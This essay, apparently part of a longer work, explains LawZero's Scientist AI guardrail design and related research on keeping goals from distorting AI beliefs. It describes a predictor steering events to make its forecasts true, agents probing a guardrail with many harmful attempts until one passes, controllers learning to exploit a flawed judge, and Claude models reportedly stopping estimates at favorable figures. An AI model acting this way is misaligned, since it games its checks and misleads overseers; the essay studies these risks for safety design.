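A surrounding program, the scaffold, decides what happens to each answer. It uses the Predictor as a guardrail by asking how likely a harm chosen by the designers would be if the answer were released, and how likely if it were not. It withholds the answer if

log odds(harm | release) − log odds(harm | no release) ≥ α,

where α is the extra risk the designers will accept. An answer about the shape of the Earth should pass easily. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes one that would not, in which a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor thinks it 55% likely that they would, but also estimates a 30% chance that saying so would cause harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing it would multiply the odds by about 42, and the user would get a symbol meaning "no prediction".

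The designers' goals determine which harms count and how much risk is too much, but they don't affect the estimate of 55%. Similarly, the caretaker sounds the alarm for a fire he thinks unlikely. The rule assumes that silence is the safe choice, which may not be true when a doctor asks about an antidote. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis.

The system should also be harder to manipulate than a language model. According to LawZero, it would treat an input telling it to ignore its previous instructions only as a record that someone wrote those words. It would likewise treat a user's opinion as a fact about the user. The system could still use that opinion as evidence, but it would gain nothing by agreeing with the user.

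### Training without consequences

Even a system trained only for accuracy might learn to influence events. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and wants to predict the result. He can make sure he is right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly.

The proposed safeguard, consequence invariance, requires that no training signal depend on what a prediction brings about once somebody uses it. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning based on results, as well as rewards for users' approval. Developers also can't choose between versions of the Predictor by how well each version's forecasts turned out after release. Training may not reward expected future accuracy either, because a capable system could plan for consequences that haven't happened yet.

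The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Training can penalise a forecast because the data don't support it, but not because it would lead to a bad outcome. Developers can record what happens after they release a forecast and use those records to train a later Predictor. But they must not let results in use influence which later Predictors they keep. A company might find this hard, since it would normally drop a version that its customers disliked.

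Fornasiere and colleagues give a simple reason to expect that the Predictor would have no goals. Pursuing a goal in a complicated world takes many choices that fit together, and a network with random initial settings is very unlikely to make them. The ideal posterior, which is the target of training, has no goals either. A goal would have to develop during training, which would never reward the Predictor for achieving one.

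Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version, based on swapping futures that were equally likely beforehand. For example, a marker might start at 0 on a number line and move left or right at random, with the released forecasts having some influence on its direction. An objective is consequence-invariant here if it gives any Predictor the same score as its mirror image, in which left and right are swapped. Training with such an objective can't favour a Predictor that steers the marker to +5 over one that steers it to −5. Bengio and colleagues point out that it could still favour a Predictor that steers the marker to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

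The mathematical condition seems too weak to exclude every bad incentive by itself. An objective that rewarded the Predictor for making the marker's path more predictable would score steering to +5 and steering to −5 equally, so it would meet the condition even though it rewarded steering. The informal rule against using consequences would exclude this objective. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relationship between the rule and the condition to future work.

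### Predictions that make themselves true

Some forecasts affect whether they come true. Researchers call this performative prediction. Suppose depositors will panic if the system announces that a bank has at least a 50% chance of failing. The bank has a 99% chance of failing if they panic and a 10% chance if they don't.

| Forecast released | Chance that the bank fails | Average squared error of the forecast |
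|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.25 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.01 |

A system rewarded for accurate forecasts would do best to forecast a 99% chance of collapse, because the forecast itself would cause the collapse. But a system that ignored its own influence could be badly wrong.

Fornasiere and colleagues' solution, which develops earlier work on AI "oracles", is to change the question the Predictor answers during training. It estimates how likely the bank would be to fail if the Predictor were to output a given number q, regardless of what it would actually output. It does this for several values of q, as in the table's second column. Because it never picks a row, it has no opportunity to choose the most advantageous forecast.

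The choice falls to the scaffold, which looks for a forecast that would still be correct after its release. In mathematical terms,

q = Q(y | x, do(release q)),

where "do" means that someone has set the forecast to q, so that its value is not itself a clue about the bank. Both 10% and 99% satisfy this equation. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold choose the safer one, by criteria that people can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a choice that ignores consequences, such as the forecast that commits itself least about the future. Both methods favour 10% here, but they could disagree in other cases.

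Sometimes no forecast is consistent with the outcome it leads to. Suppose the police will guard a house only if the system forecasts at least a 50% chance of a burglary. The real chance is 5% if they guard the house and 80% if they don't, so any forecast below 50% is too low and any other is too high. Bengio and colleagues would allow the scaffold to release the forecast with the smallest error, just under 50%. That leaves the house unguarded with an 80% chance of a burglary, so the scaffold would also need its guardrail to detect the danger.

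Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to these "if you were to output q" questions remains an open problem. The data can show what happened after someone released a forecast, but not what would have happened if they had released a different one. Bengio and colleagues suggest training the Predictor on simple artificial cases in which forecasts affect the result. It is unclear how well this would prepare it for a real bank run, where the answer depends on how thousands of people react to the forecast and to one another.

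### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

Bengio and colleagues also try to limit the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident. For a given harm, they call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of that harm by more than an agreed amount, compared with never releasing any predictions. They then prove that

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

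Randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share in a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

They expect R to be tiny because serious harm usually takes many mistakes that fit together. In their example, the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and to harm 100 healthy users it must wrongly approve 100 risky replies to each of them. If 1% of Predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

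Bengio and colleagues stress that this figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because one fault could produce all 10,000 mistakes. If one Predictor in 5,000 had a general blind spot for slow psychological harm, the share would be at least 1 in 5,000. They accept that such a systematic error would make a Predictor dangerous, but expect these errors to be rare.

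Bengio uses Go to make a similar argument. If one move in a hundred is good and a game takes 100 moves, a player who moves at random has a chance of about 10⁻²⁰⁰ of playing well throughout. But Go programs regularly play well because their designers reward them for winning. So the initial rarity of dangerous Predictors protects us only if C is also small. Consequence invariance matters here because training that never responds to consequences has nothing comparable to the reward for winning that would lead it towards a dangerous Predictor. It could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident if they shared some feature that makes a network easier to train.

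The proof assumes that C is limited and then takes only a few lines, which Bengio and colleagues call algebraic. The result depends almost entirely on how large C and R are, and neither can be calculated in practice. To measure R directly, researchers would need random networks that happened to be as accurate as trained ones, and they might never find any. They could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar scores, but failing to find any would not prove that R is small.

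The bound applies to dangerous patterns of error in the Predictor itself. It doesn't cover people who use the Predictor's honest answers to do harm, or isolated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also relies on the ideal posterior to define danger, and that posterior may be wrong. If nothing in the data suggests that a new chemical is poisonous, a perfect Predictor will say the chemical is safe, and the Predictor will still count as safe under the theorem.

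Small risks can also accumulate. If each answer multiplies the odds of a harm by 1.01, the guardrail may approve every one, but 500 such answers would together multiply the odds by about 145. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume that, even with the ideal posterior behind the guardrail, the total risk would be acceptable. They leave systems of several interacting Predictors to future work.

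### Objections and missing experiments

Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a network might contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the task of extracting this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge". Bengio doesn't claim to have solved it. He argues that with enough data and computing power, the Predictor's confident answers would be trustworthy, although it might answer "unknown" to a question it could have settled. Unnecessary "unknown" answers are acceptable in a guardrail, which can withhold anything whose safety is uncertain.

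Future harms are rarely certain, so Bengio proposes asking whether the ideal probability of a harm lies between, say, 0.90 and 0.95. The statement that it does is either true or false, even though nobody yet knows whether the harm will happen. A network could still explain itself well on most questions but give misleading answers on those that matter for safety. Bengio and colleagues reply that this would take a rare, coordinated pattern of errors, an argument that again depends on C and R being small.

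The forum post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a different problem. If someone asked the system how to cure cancer, the answer could include building an AI agent to do it. Although the Predictor doesn't write plans and the guardrail might block a dangerous answer, another program could propose thousands of plans, have the Predictor score them, and carry out the best. The combined system would pursue a goal even though its forecasts were honest. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and their safety argument doesn't cover agents built around the Predictor.

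An agent of this kind would also test the guardrail much harder than an ordinary user would. Suppose the guardrail approves 1% of harmful actions. If an agent tries 200 different harmful actions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 87%. Bengio says designers will have to make sure agents don't exploit the guardrail's weaknesses in this way. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats the Scientist AI as one layer of protection that needs independent checks and operational controls alongside it.

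The post's other main objection is that good science requires actively seeking information, which a system with no goals would not do. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast, reports that Bengio has extended the design to capable agents in newer research and believes the safety guarantees still hold. Wiblin also reports that critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice, and think it may arrive too late to matter because leading AI systems are improving so quickly.

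In that interview, published by 80,000 Hours, Bengio says making AI honest requires changing only the training objective and the way the data are processed. Both changes are large, and there is little direct evidence about either. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, which announced LawZero's formal argument in July 2026, proposed experiments to test the argument's assumptions but reported no results. LawZero has published an experiment on whether language models can recognise certain kinds of noise in their own internal activity, one of which is common in training. The experiment is relevant to whether a model could tell when it is being trained, but it doesn't test the Predictor.

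Sutradhar and Roger's experiment with a marked part of a language model's prompt offers some indirect encouragement. It suggests that a network can learn to use a mark to tell one kind of statement from another. But their model learned to accept the marked claims, whereas the Predictor would have to weigh attributed claims against the evidence.

A more direct test would use Slocum and colleagues' 40,000 documents about baking cakes at 450°F. Researchers could train one model on the unchanged documents, and another on versions that attribute every claim to its source and on some real oven measurements. They could then ask both models what temperature to use and what the documents' writers would recommend. If contextualisation works, the second model should answer the two questions differently. Bengio and colleagues would start the real Predictor from random settings, but they say experiments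 that adapt an existing language model could provide early evidence.

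## Designs in which goals set the effort but not the answer

Some critics of the Scientist AI doubt that a system with no drive to look for evidence could do good science. Byrnes raises a similar doubt in a footnote to *Valence & Beliefs*. If an AI can apply its full intelligence and motivation to directing its own thinking and choosing what to learn from, he expects it to be at least somewhat prone to motivated reasoning. He doubts that an AI without this ability will ever match people at innovative science. In his view, designers could keep an AI's desires out of its beliefs only by severely limiting its competence or slowing its learning.

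The claim about science is hard to test. Byrnes gave OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, as an example of a system that can't direct its own thinking. Newer language models write out long chains of reasoning and choose what to try next, so their successes don't show what a system without that control could do. According to *new version of intro to brain like agi safety*, a forum summary of his revised work, Byrnes thinks today's models still have large gaps in planning and carrying out long projects. Those gaps don't show it either, because they could have many causes. The claim also assumes that one system has to do everything. A system that only judged claims could contribute to new science if a person or another program chose the questions and designed the experiments.

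The claim about motivated reasoning depends on how a system chooses its thoughts. In Byrnes's account of people, an unpleasant ending lowers the valence of every thought that leads to it. A designer could use a different rule, such as the one Byrnes describes in *Reward Is Not Enough*. A young songbird has to learn to sing well and decide when to practise. The part of its brain that produces the song gets more reward when the song sounds better, while the part that schedules its time gets more reward for practising when the song sounds worse. A bad performance therefore makes the bird practise more, whereas a single reward for sounding good might teach it to avoid singing.

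### What evidence is worth

Decision theory offers another such rule, which is to look into whatever would most improve the decision. Suppose an agent can take a sure payment of 10 or a gamble that pays 20 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 8 on average, so the agent should take the 10. Now suppose it can first run a perfect check on whether the gamble will win. It will gamble if the answer is yes and take the 10 if the answer is no, which is worth

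0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14.

The check raises the expected value from 10 to 14, so the agent should pay up to 4 for it. If every payment were ten times as large, it should pay up to 40, but the probability of winning would still be 0.4.

A less reliable check is worth less.

| How often the check is right | Chance of winning after a "yes" | Expected value with the check | Most the agent should pay |
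|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 14 | 4 |
| 80% | 73% | 12 | 2 |
| 60% | 50% | 10 | 0 |

The weakest check changes the agent's belief, but even after a "yes" the gamble is worth only 10, so the agent gains nothing by switching to it.

Suppose instead that an agent chooses its thoughts for how pleasant they are, and that good news about the gamble brings it 5 units of pleasure and bad news 5 units of distress. The perfect check then scores 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, and the agent refuses it even when it is free. If the agent's feelings grow in proportion to the stakes, multiplying the payments by ten lowers the score to −10, so the agent is most reluctant to check when checking is most valuable.

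The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Let f(j, k) be the contribution to act j's expected utility from the cases in which the evidence turns out to be k. An agent that looks first can choose the best act for each k, while one that doesn't look has to choose a single act for all of them. Good's result follows from the inequality

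Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

In the example, the gamble contributes 8 from the winning cases and 0 from the losing ones, while the sure payment contributes 4 and 6. Looking at the evidence before choosing gives 8 + 6 = 14, and choosing without looking gives the larger of 8 + 0 and 4 + 6, which is 10. The two totals are equal only if the same act is best whatever the evidence shows.

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked in 1957 why people should prefer a probability that takes account of more evidence. Torsell shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had given a closely related argument in 1931, and that Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note. Good also applied his theorem to evidence an agent already has, by treating the agent's memory as a record and consulting it as a kind of observation. On this view, the caretaker who avoids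 recalling the boiler's repair history is much like someone who refuses to make an easy check.

The theorem assumes that the evidence is free in every way that matters to the agent, so a woman who declines a genetic test because she dreads the result doesn't contradict it. It also assumes that the agent expects to follow Bayes' rule and choose sensibly afterwards, so someone who knows that she overreacts to alarming news may have a reason not to read it. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the theorem also fails for agents with imprecise probabilities, such as someone who puts the chance of winning between 30% and 50% without settling on a single number.

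### What thinking is worth

A step of reasoning takes time, so an agent can ask whether it is worth the time, just as it can with a check. Good and James Matheson both suggested this in 1968, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald had developed it into a theory by 1991. They defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs that computation and then continues in the best way, minus a penalty for the time all this thinking takes. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes choosing computations as a decision problem in which the states are states of belief and the actions are computations. The agent stops thinking when no computation has a positive value.

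Working out the best sequence of computations can take a lot of computation, so designers often use a shortcut that looks only one step ahead. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) show in *Selecting Computations* that this shortcut tends to stop too early. For example, the check that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing on its own, so an agent that considers only the next check would never run it. But two independent checks of this kind will both return "yes" 24% of the time, and the gamble is then worth 12, which is 2 more than the alternative. The pair is therefore worth 0.24 × 2, or 0.48.

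Hay and colleagues also prove an upper limit on an ideal agent's effort. The average number of computations it performs can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the amount each computation subtracts from its payoff. If that amount is 0.5, the agent facing the gamble should perform at most 8 computations on average, or at most 80 if the stakes are ten times as high.

One of their examples shows that the option most worth examining need not be the most attractive one. Option A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, option B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a third option is certain to be worth 0. Finding out the true value of A or B reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. B looks best, with an average of 1, but examining it is pointless because the agent would still choose it if it were worth only 0.25. Examining A is worthwhile even though its average is only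 0. Half the time A is worth 1.5, which is 0.5 more than B's average, so the expected gain is 0.25, more than the 0.2 lost by examining it.

Some game-playing programs decide which moves to simulate using rules that mathematicians developed for gamblers choosing between slot machines. A gambler loses money on each bad machine, but simulating a bad move takes a program no more computation than simulating a good one. The rules therefore lead programs to neglect moves that currently look poor. Hay and colleagues tested rules designed for simulation, which did better on simple choice problems and in Go. People make a similar mistake when they avoid imagining failure because it hurts, since they are treating an imagined loss too much like a real one.

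### People as users of limited resources

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same reasoning to human psychology. They score a mental strategy by the expected utility of its result minus the utility lost to the time and effort it takes, and ask whether people use the strategy with the highest score. People needn't calculate this, since evolution and learning may have already found good strategies for most of their decisions. Satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough, can be the best way to choose when examining each further option takes a lot of time or effort.

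Even a sensible use of effort can distort a belief. Lieder and Griffiths discuss people's tendency to think mostly about the best and worst outcomes. This may be a reasonable way to use limited attention, since those outcomes matter most, but they add that it can produce an irrational fear of flying. Suppose a nervous passenger imagines ten flights, and two of them crash. Imagining crashes more often than they happen could help her decide what to do in one. But if she takes two in ten as the risk, she has treated the flights she selected as a fair sample, and she overestimates the chance of a crash because a crash would be so serious. To avoid this, she would have to weight each imagined flight to reflect how likely it really is.

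Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes go from recommending a research method to claiming that people are resource-rational. The experiments on wishful thinking give some reason to be cautious about that claim. Engelmann and colleagues found that people worked harder when accuracy paid more, as the theory predicts. But in Hart and colleagues' review, people didn't look any harder for opposing material when an issue affected them personally.

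### Controllers that learn to please the judge

Suppose an artificial agent has two parts, a controller that decides what to think about and a judge that turns the evidence into probabilities. In the formal models of Hay and colleagues and *Learning to select computations*, the agent's reward when it stops thinking is the expected value of the best available act, according to its own beliefs. This is harmless if the judge follows Bayes' rule perfectly, because the controller's choice of evidence then can't change the judge's beliefs on average. If the judge is imperfect, the controller can increase the reward by choosing evidence that makes the judge overestimate the value of an act.

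The agent facing the gamble might consult a flatterer who always says that it will win. The flatterer's opinion is worthless, so its likelihood ratio is 1, but the judge wrongly assigns it a ratio of 3. The judge's estimate of the probability of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.67, and it now values the gamble at 13.3. That is more than the expected 13 that the agent would get by using the perfect check, if the check costs 1. A controller rewarded with the judge's valuation will therefore learn to consult the flatterer, and the agent will take a gamble that is really worth 8.

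This can happen without the controller finding any thought pleasant, which supports Byrnes's claim that some susceptibility is hard to avoid. Rewarding the controller based on real results would correct the problem, since the gamble would keep losing 60% of the time. That remedy works only where results arrive reasonably soon, as they do for Byrnes's umbrella but not for most political opinions. Byrnes also expects a sufficiently capable AI to recognise that accurate beliefs are useful and to learn habits that correct for much of the distortion. His dilemma therefore allows designs to differ greatly in how much goals distort beliefs.

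### Rewarding nothing but accuracy

A designer could instead let an agent direct its own thinking but reward it only for accurate forecasts. One common method penalises a forecast q by (q − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent thinks the event has probability p, it expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is smallest when q = p. With p at 0.4, an honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.24, and a forecast of 0.6 has one of 0.28.

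The designer can also make the agent work harder on important questions by increasing the whole penalty. Multiplying it by ten makes further research ten times as valuable, but the best forecast is still p, just as higher stakes in the gamble raised the value of the check without changing the 0.4. This fails if the designer increases the penalty for only one kind of error. If the first term counts double, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, the best forecast becomes 2p/(1 + p), so an agent that thinks a danger 40% likely will report 57%. The person using the forecast should instead account for the relative harm of the two errors afterwards, as the caretaker does when he decides whether to sound the alarm.

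An agent like this starts with no reason to prefer one answer. It may gain a stake in the answer once it commits to a forecast, because a forecast of 0.9 carries a penalty of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Like LawZero's footballer, it could then gain by making its forecast come true. Scoring the agent again each time it revises a forecast gives it a reason to look for contrary evidence, but doesn't remove the incentive to interfere with events. The agent can also keep its penalties low by choosing easy questions, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, so somebody else has to set the questions or reward it for improving on an obvious guess. And it can't be trained on questions that nobody will ever settle.

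### A market in logical claims

Good's theorem describes learning from observation, but an agent can also learn by thinking about what it already knows. Bayes' rule handles this poorly because a perfect Bayesian has to be certain of every logical truth, including whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A real reasoner may be unsure, and working out the digit should change the probability it assigns even though it has observed nothing new. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that gives probabilities to such claims and improves them over time.

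The algorithm works like a stock market. A share in a claim pays one dollar if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, and its price is the probability the algorithm assigns to the claim. Programs called traders buy and sell shares, while a slow process settles some of the claims by proving theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues require, roughly, that no trader that runs efficiently can make unlimited profits from the market's mistakes while risking only a limited amount.

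Suppose a market trades shares in the claim "this digit of π is a 7" for each of many distant digits. A share costs 15 cents and pays a dollar if its claim is true. About one in ten of the claims is true, so a share is worth 10 cents on average. A trader that sells these shares will therefore gain an average of 5 cents on each, and one whose program always favours sevens will lose an average of 5 cents on each share it buys. As the seller gains money with which to influence prices and the buyer runs out, the price moves towards 10 cents. Any bias that makes a trader lose money eventually stops affecting the price, whether it comes from a wish or a programming error, and nobody has to discover its source.

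Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently, its guarantees hold only in the long run, and they give poor bounds on how long that is. It also includes no method for choosing what to think about. Russell and Wefald's theory addresses that choice, but assumes that the agent already has a method for updating its beliefs as it thinks. A practical design would need both methods. A market also offers less protection on claims that are never proved or disproved.

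### Separate evaluators for language models

Developers have begun to add controllers and evaluators to language models, mainly to save computation. *Think or Not?* (2025) reports that longer reasoning brings diminishing returns and sometimes makes answers worse. It proposes stopping a model as soon as its probabilities are concentrated enough on one answer, and finds that this improved accuracy and efficiency in tests with five models and six benchmarks. The rule does not depend on which answer anyone would like. However, it relies on the model's confidence, so a preference that made the model overconfident in a welcome answer would also make it stop there too soon.

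Other designs take the decision about effort away from the reasoning model. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) concludes that reasoning models fail to ration computation across questions. *MetaCtrl* (2026) gives this job to an outside controller, which decides whether the model should continue, change direction or stop, based on whether more thinking is worth the extra computation. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) proposes a theoretical framework that divides the work into monitoring, generating and checking.

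The strongest result comes from *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), which describes an agent that explicitly decides what work is worth doing and assesses the results. In tests on four benchmarks with three leading models, the agent beat simpler forms of control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings. Its judgements of the work were also more reliable than the confidence of the models that did the work. These results are good reasons to separate effort from judgement, but they concern ordinary performance and don't show that separation reduces wishful thinking.

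Betley and colleagues' bet on giraffe spots, in which Claude Opus 4.6 kept estimating until it reached a favorable figure, would make a good test. Researchers could let a controller that never sees the bet decide when to stop, and have a second model that hasn't seen it either combine all the estimates. This should prevent motivated stopping. It wouldn't help much with Claude Opus 4.7, because that model's estimates drifted as it worked and would already be biased when they reached the second model.

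An evaluator also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose the first model is wrong 20% of the time, and the evaluator independently misses 20% of those errors. Then 4% of the answers will be undetected errors. If the evaluator instead misses half of the errors because it shares the first model's blind spots, and still misses 20% of the rest, the figure rises to 12%. Two models with similar training data could easily share blind spots, and if both learned from people's approval, the evaluator may approve flattering answers too. The generator and estimator in Fornasiere and colleagues' proposal face the same risk.

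| Design | What allocates effort | What judges | What trains the judge | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-of-computation controller | The controller, by expected gain | The agent's own beliefs | Prediction errors | The controller can exploit the judge's errors |
| Forecaster rewarded for accuracy | The forecaster | The forecaster | Scores on settled questions | Easy questions and influence over events |
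| Logical induction | A fixed procedure | Market prices | Traders' gains and losses | Enormous cost |
| Language model with an evaluator | A controller | The evaluator | Often the same kind of training as the worker's | Shared errors |

### Blind analysis in physics

Physicists have long imposed a similar division on themselves through blind analysis, in which they hide the result until they have finished choosing their methods. In the early 1930s Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, which he calculated from an angle in his apparatus. He asked his machinist to pick an angle near 340 degrees, and measured it precisely only when the rest of the analysis was complete. In the Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, two physicists outside the team kept the exact frequency of the experiment's main clock secret until the team was ready to see its first result in 2021.

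Physicists often hide a result from themselves during analysis by having a computer add a secret number to it. Suppose the real measurement is 5.2, theory predicts 5.0, and the secret number is 3.7. The physicists see 8.9. They can still compare two ways of analysing the data, because the secret number shifts both equally, but they can't tell whether either one agrees with the theory. They may still look harder for mistakes because the question is important, but they can't decide when to stop looking based on whether they like the answer.

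Some of the best evidence for hiding information in this way comes from medicine. In 2012 Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues brought together 21 clinical trials in which one assessor knew which treatment each patient had received and another did not. The assessors who knew exaggerated the benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by an average of 36%. Because both assessors judged the same outcome in the same trial, differences between patients can't easily explain the gap. The outcomes called for subjective judgement, so the figure may not apply to physics, where the evidence is mostly historical. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff showed that physicists had often underestimated the uncertainty in their measurements of physical constants. We would expect this if physicists stopped looking for errors once their results agreed with earlier ones, but ordinary overconfidence could also explain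 it.

Blinding doesn't protect against faulty evidence. In 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos sent from CERN to Italy had arrived about 60 billionths of a second earlier than light would have. The physicists had analysed their data blind, but a badly connected optical fibre had disturbed the timing. Surprise at the answer was useful here because it made people look for the fault. Blinding also leaves physicists free to choose which questions to study, and it can delay the discovery of a mistake that the result would have made obvious.

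### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

A forensic examiner often has to compare an unclear trace from a crime scene with a clear sample from a suspect. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the examiners first noticed real similarities, then began to see features in the Madrid print that only Mayfield's prints suggested. Simon and Read's detective makes the same mistake with the smudged print.

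Dan Krane and colleagues proposed sequential unmasking in 2008 as a safeguard for DNA analysis. The examiner interprets the crime-scene sample and records the interpretation before seeing the suspect's profile. Later versions extend the idea to fingerprints and other comparisons. Some let examiners revise the first interpretation within limits, as long as they record what changed.

Bradford Ulery and colleagues found in 2015 that such revisions are common. They had 170 fingerprint examiners mark the features of a crime-scene print before and after seeing the comparison print. In about 90% of the cases where examiners decided that the two prints came from the same person, they had added or removed features. Many of these changes may have been legitimate, since a clear print can help an examiner find features in an unclear one. But in the study's one wrong match, the examiner had added almost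 all of the matching features during the comparison.

In another study, from 2011, Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian gave a difficult mixed DNA sample from a real rape case to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. The original analysts, who did know about it, had concluded that they couldn't exclude one suspect. Only one of the 17 agreed, while 12 excluded him and four found the evidence inconclusive. Knowledge of the case may have influenced the original analysts, but their laboratory could also have used different standards, and the 17 disagreed with one another as well. Neither study measured how many errors sequential unmasking prevents in practice.

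The procedure also depends on decisions made by people other than the examiner. Detectives choose which suspects to investigate and which objects to test, so an examiner can judge every sample fairly and still contribute to a one-sided case. Somebody who knows the case has to decide what the examiner may see and when, and could leave out something important, such as the kind of surface a print came from. A second examiner adds little protection if she knows what the first one concluded, as the examiners who confirmed the Mayfield match did. Keeping that conclusion from her takes more staff and time, which a small laboratory may not have. Such a laboratory could reserve the full procedure for unclear samples in serious cases, where a mistake is more likely and more harmful.
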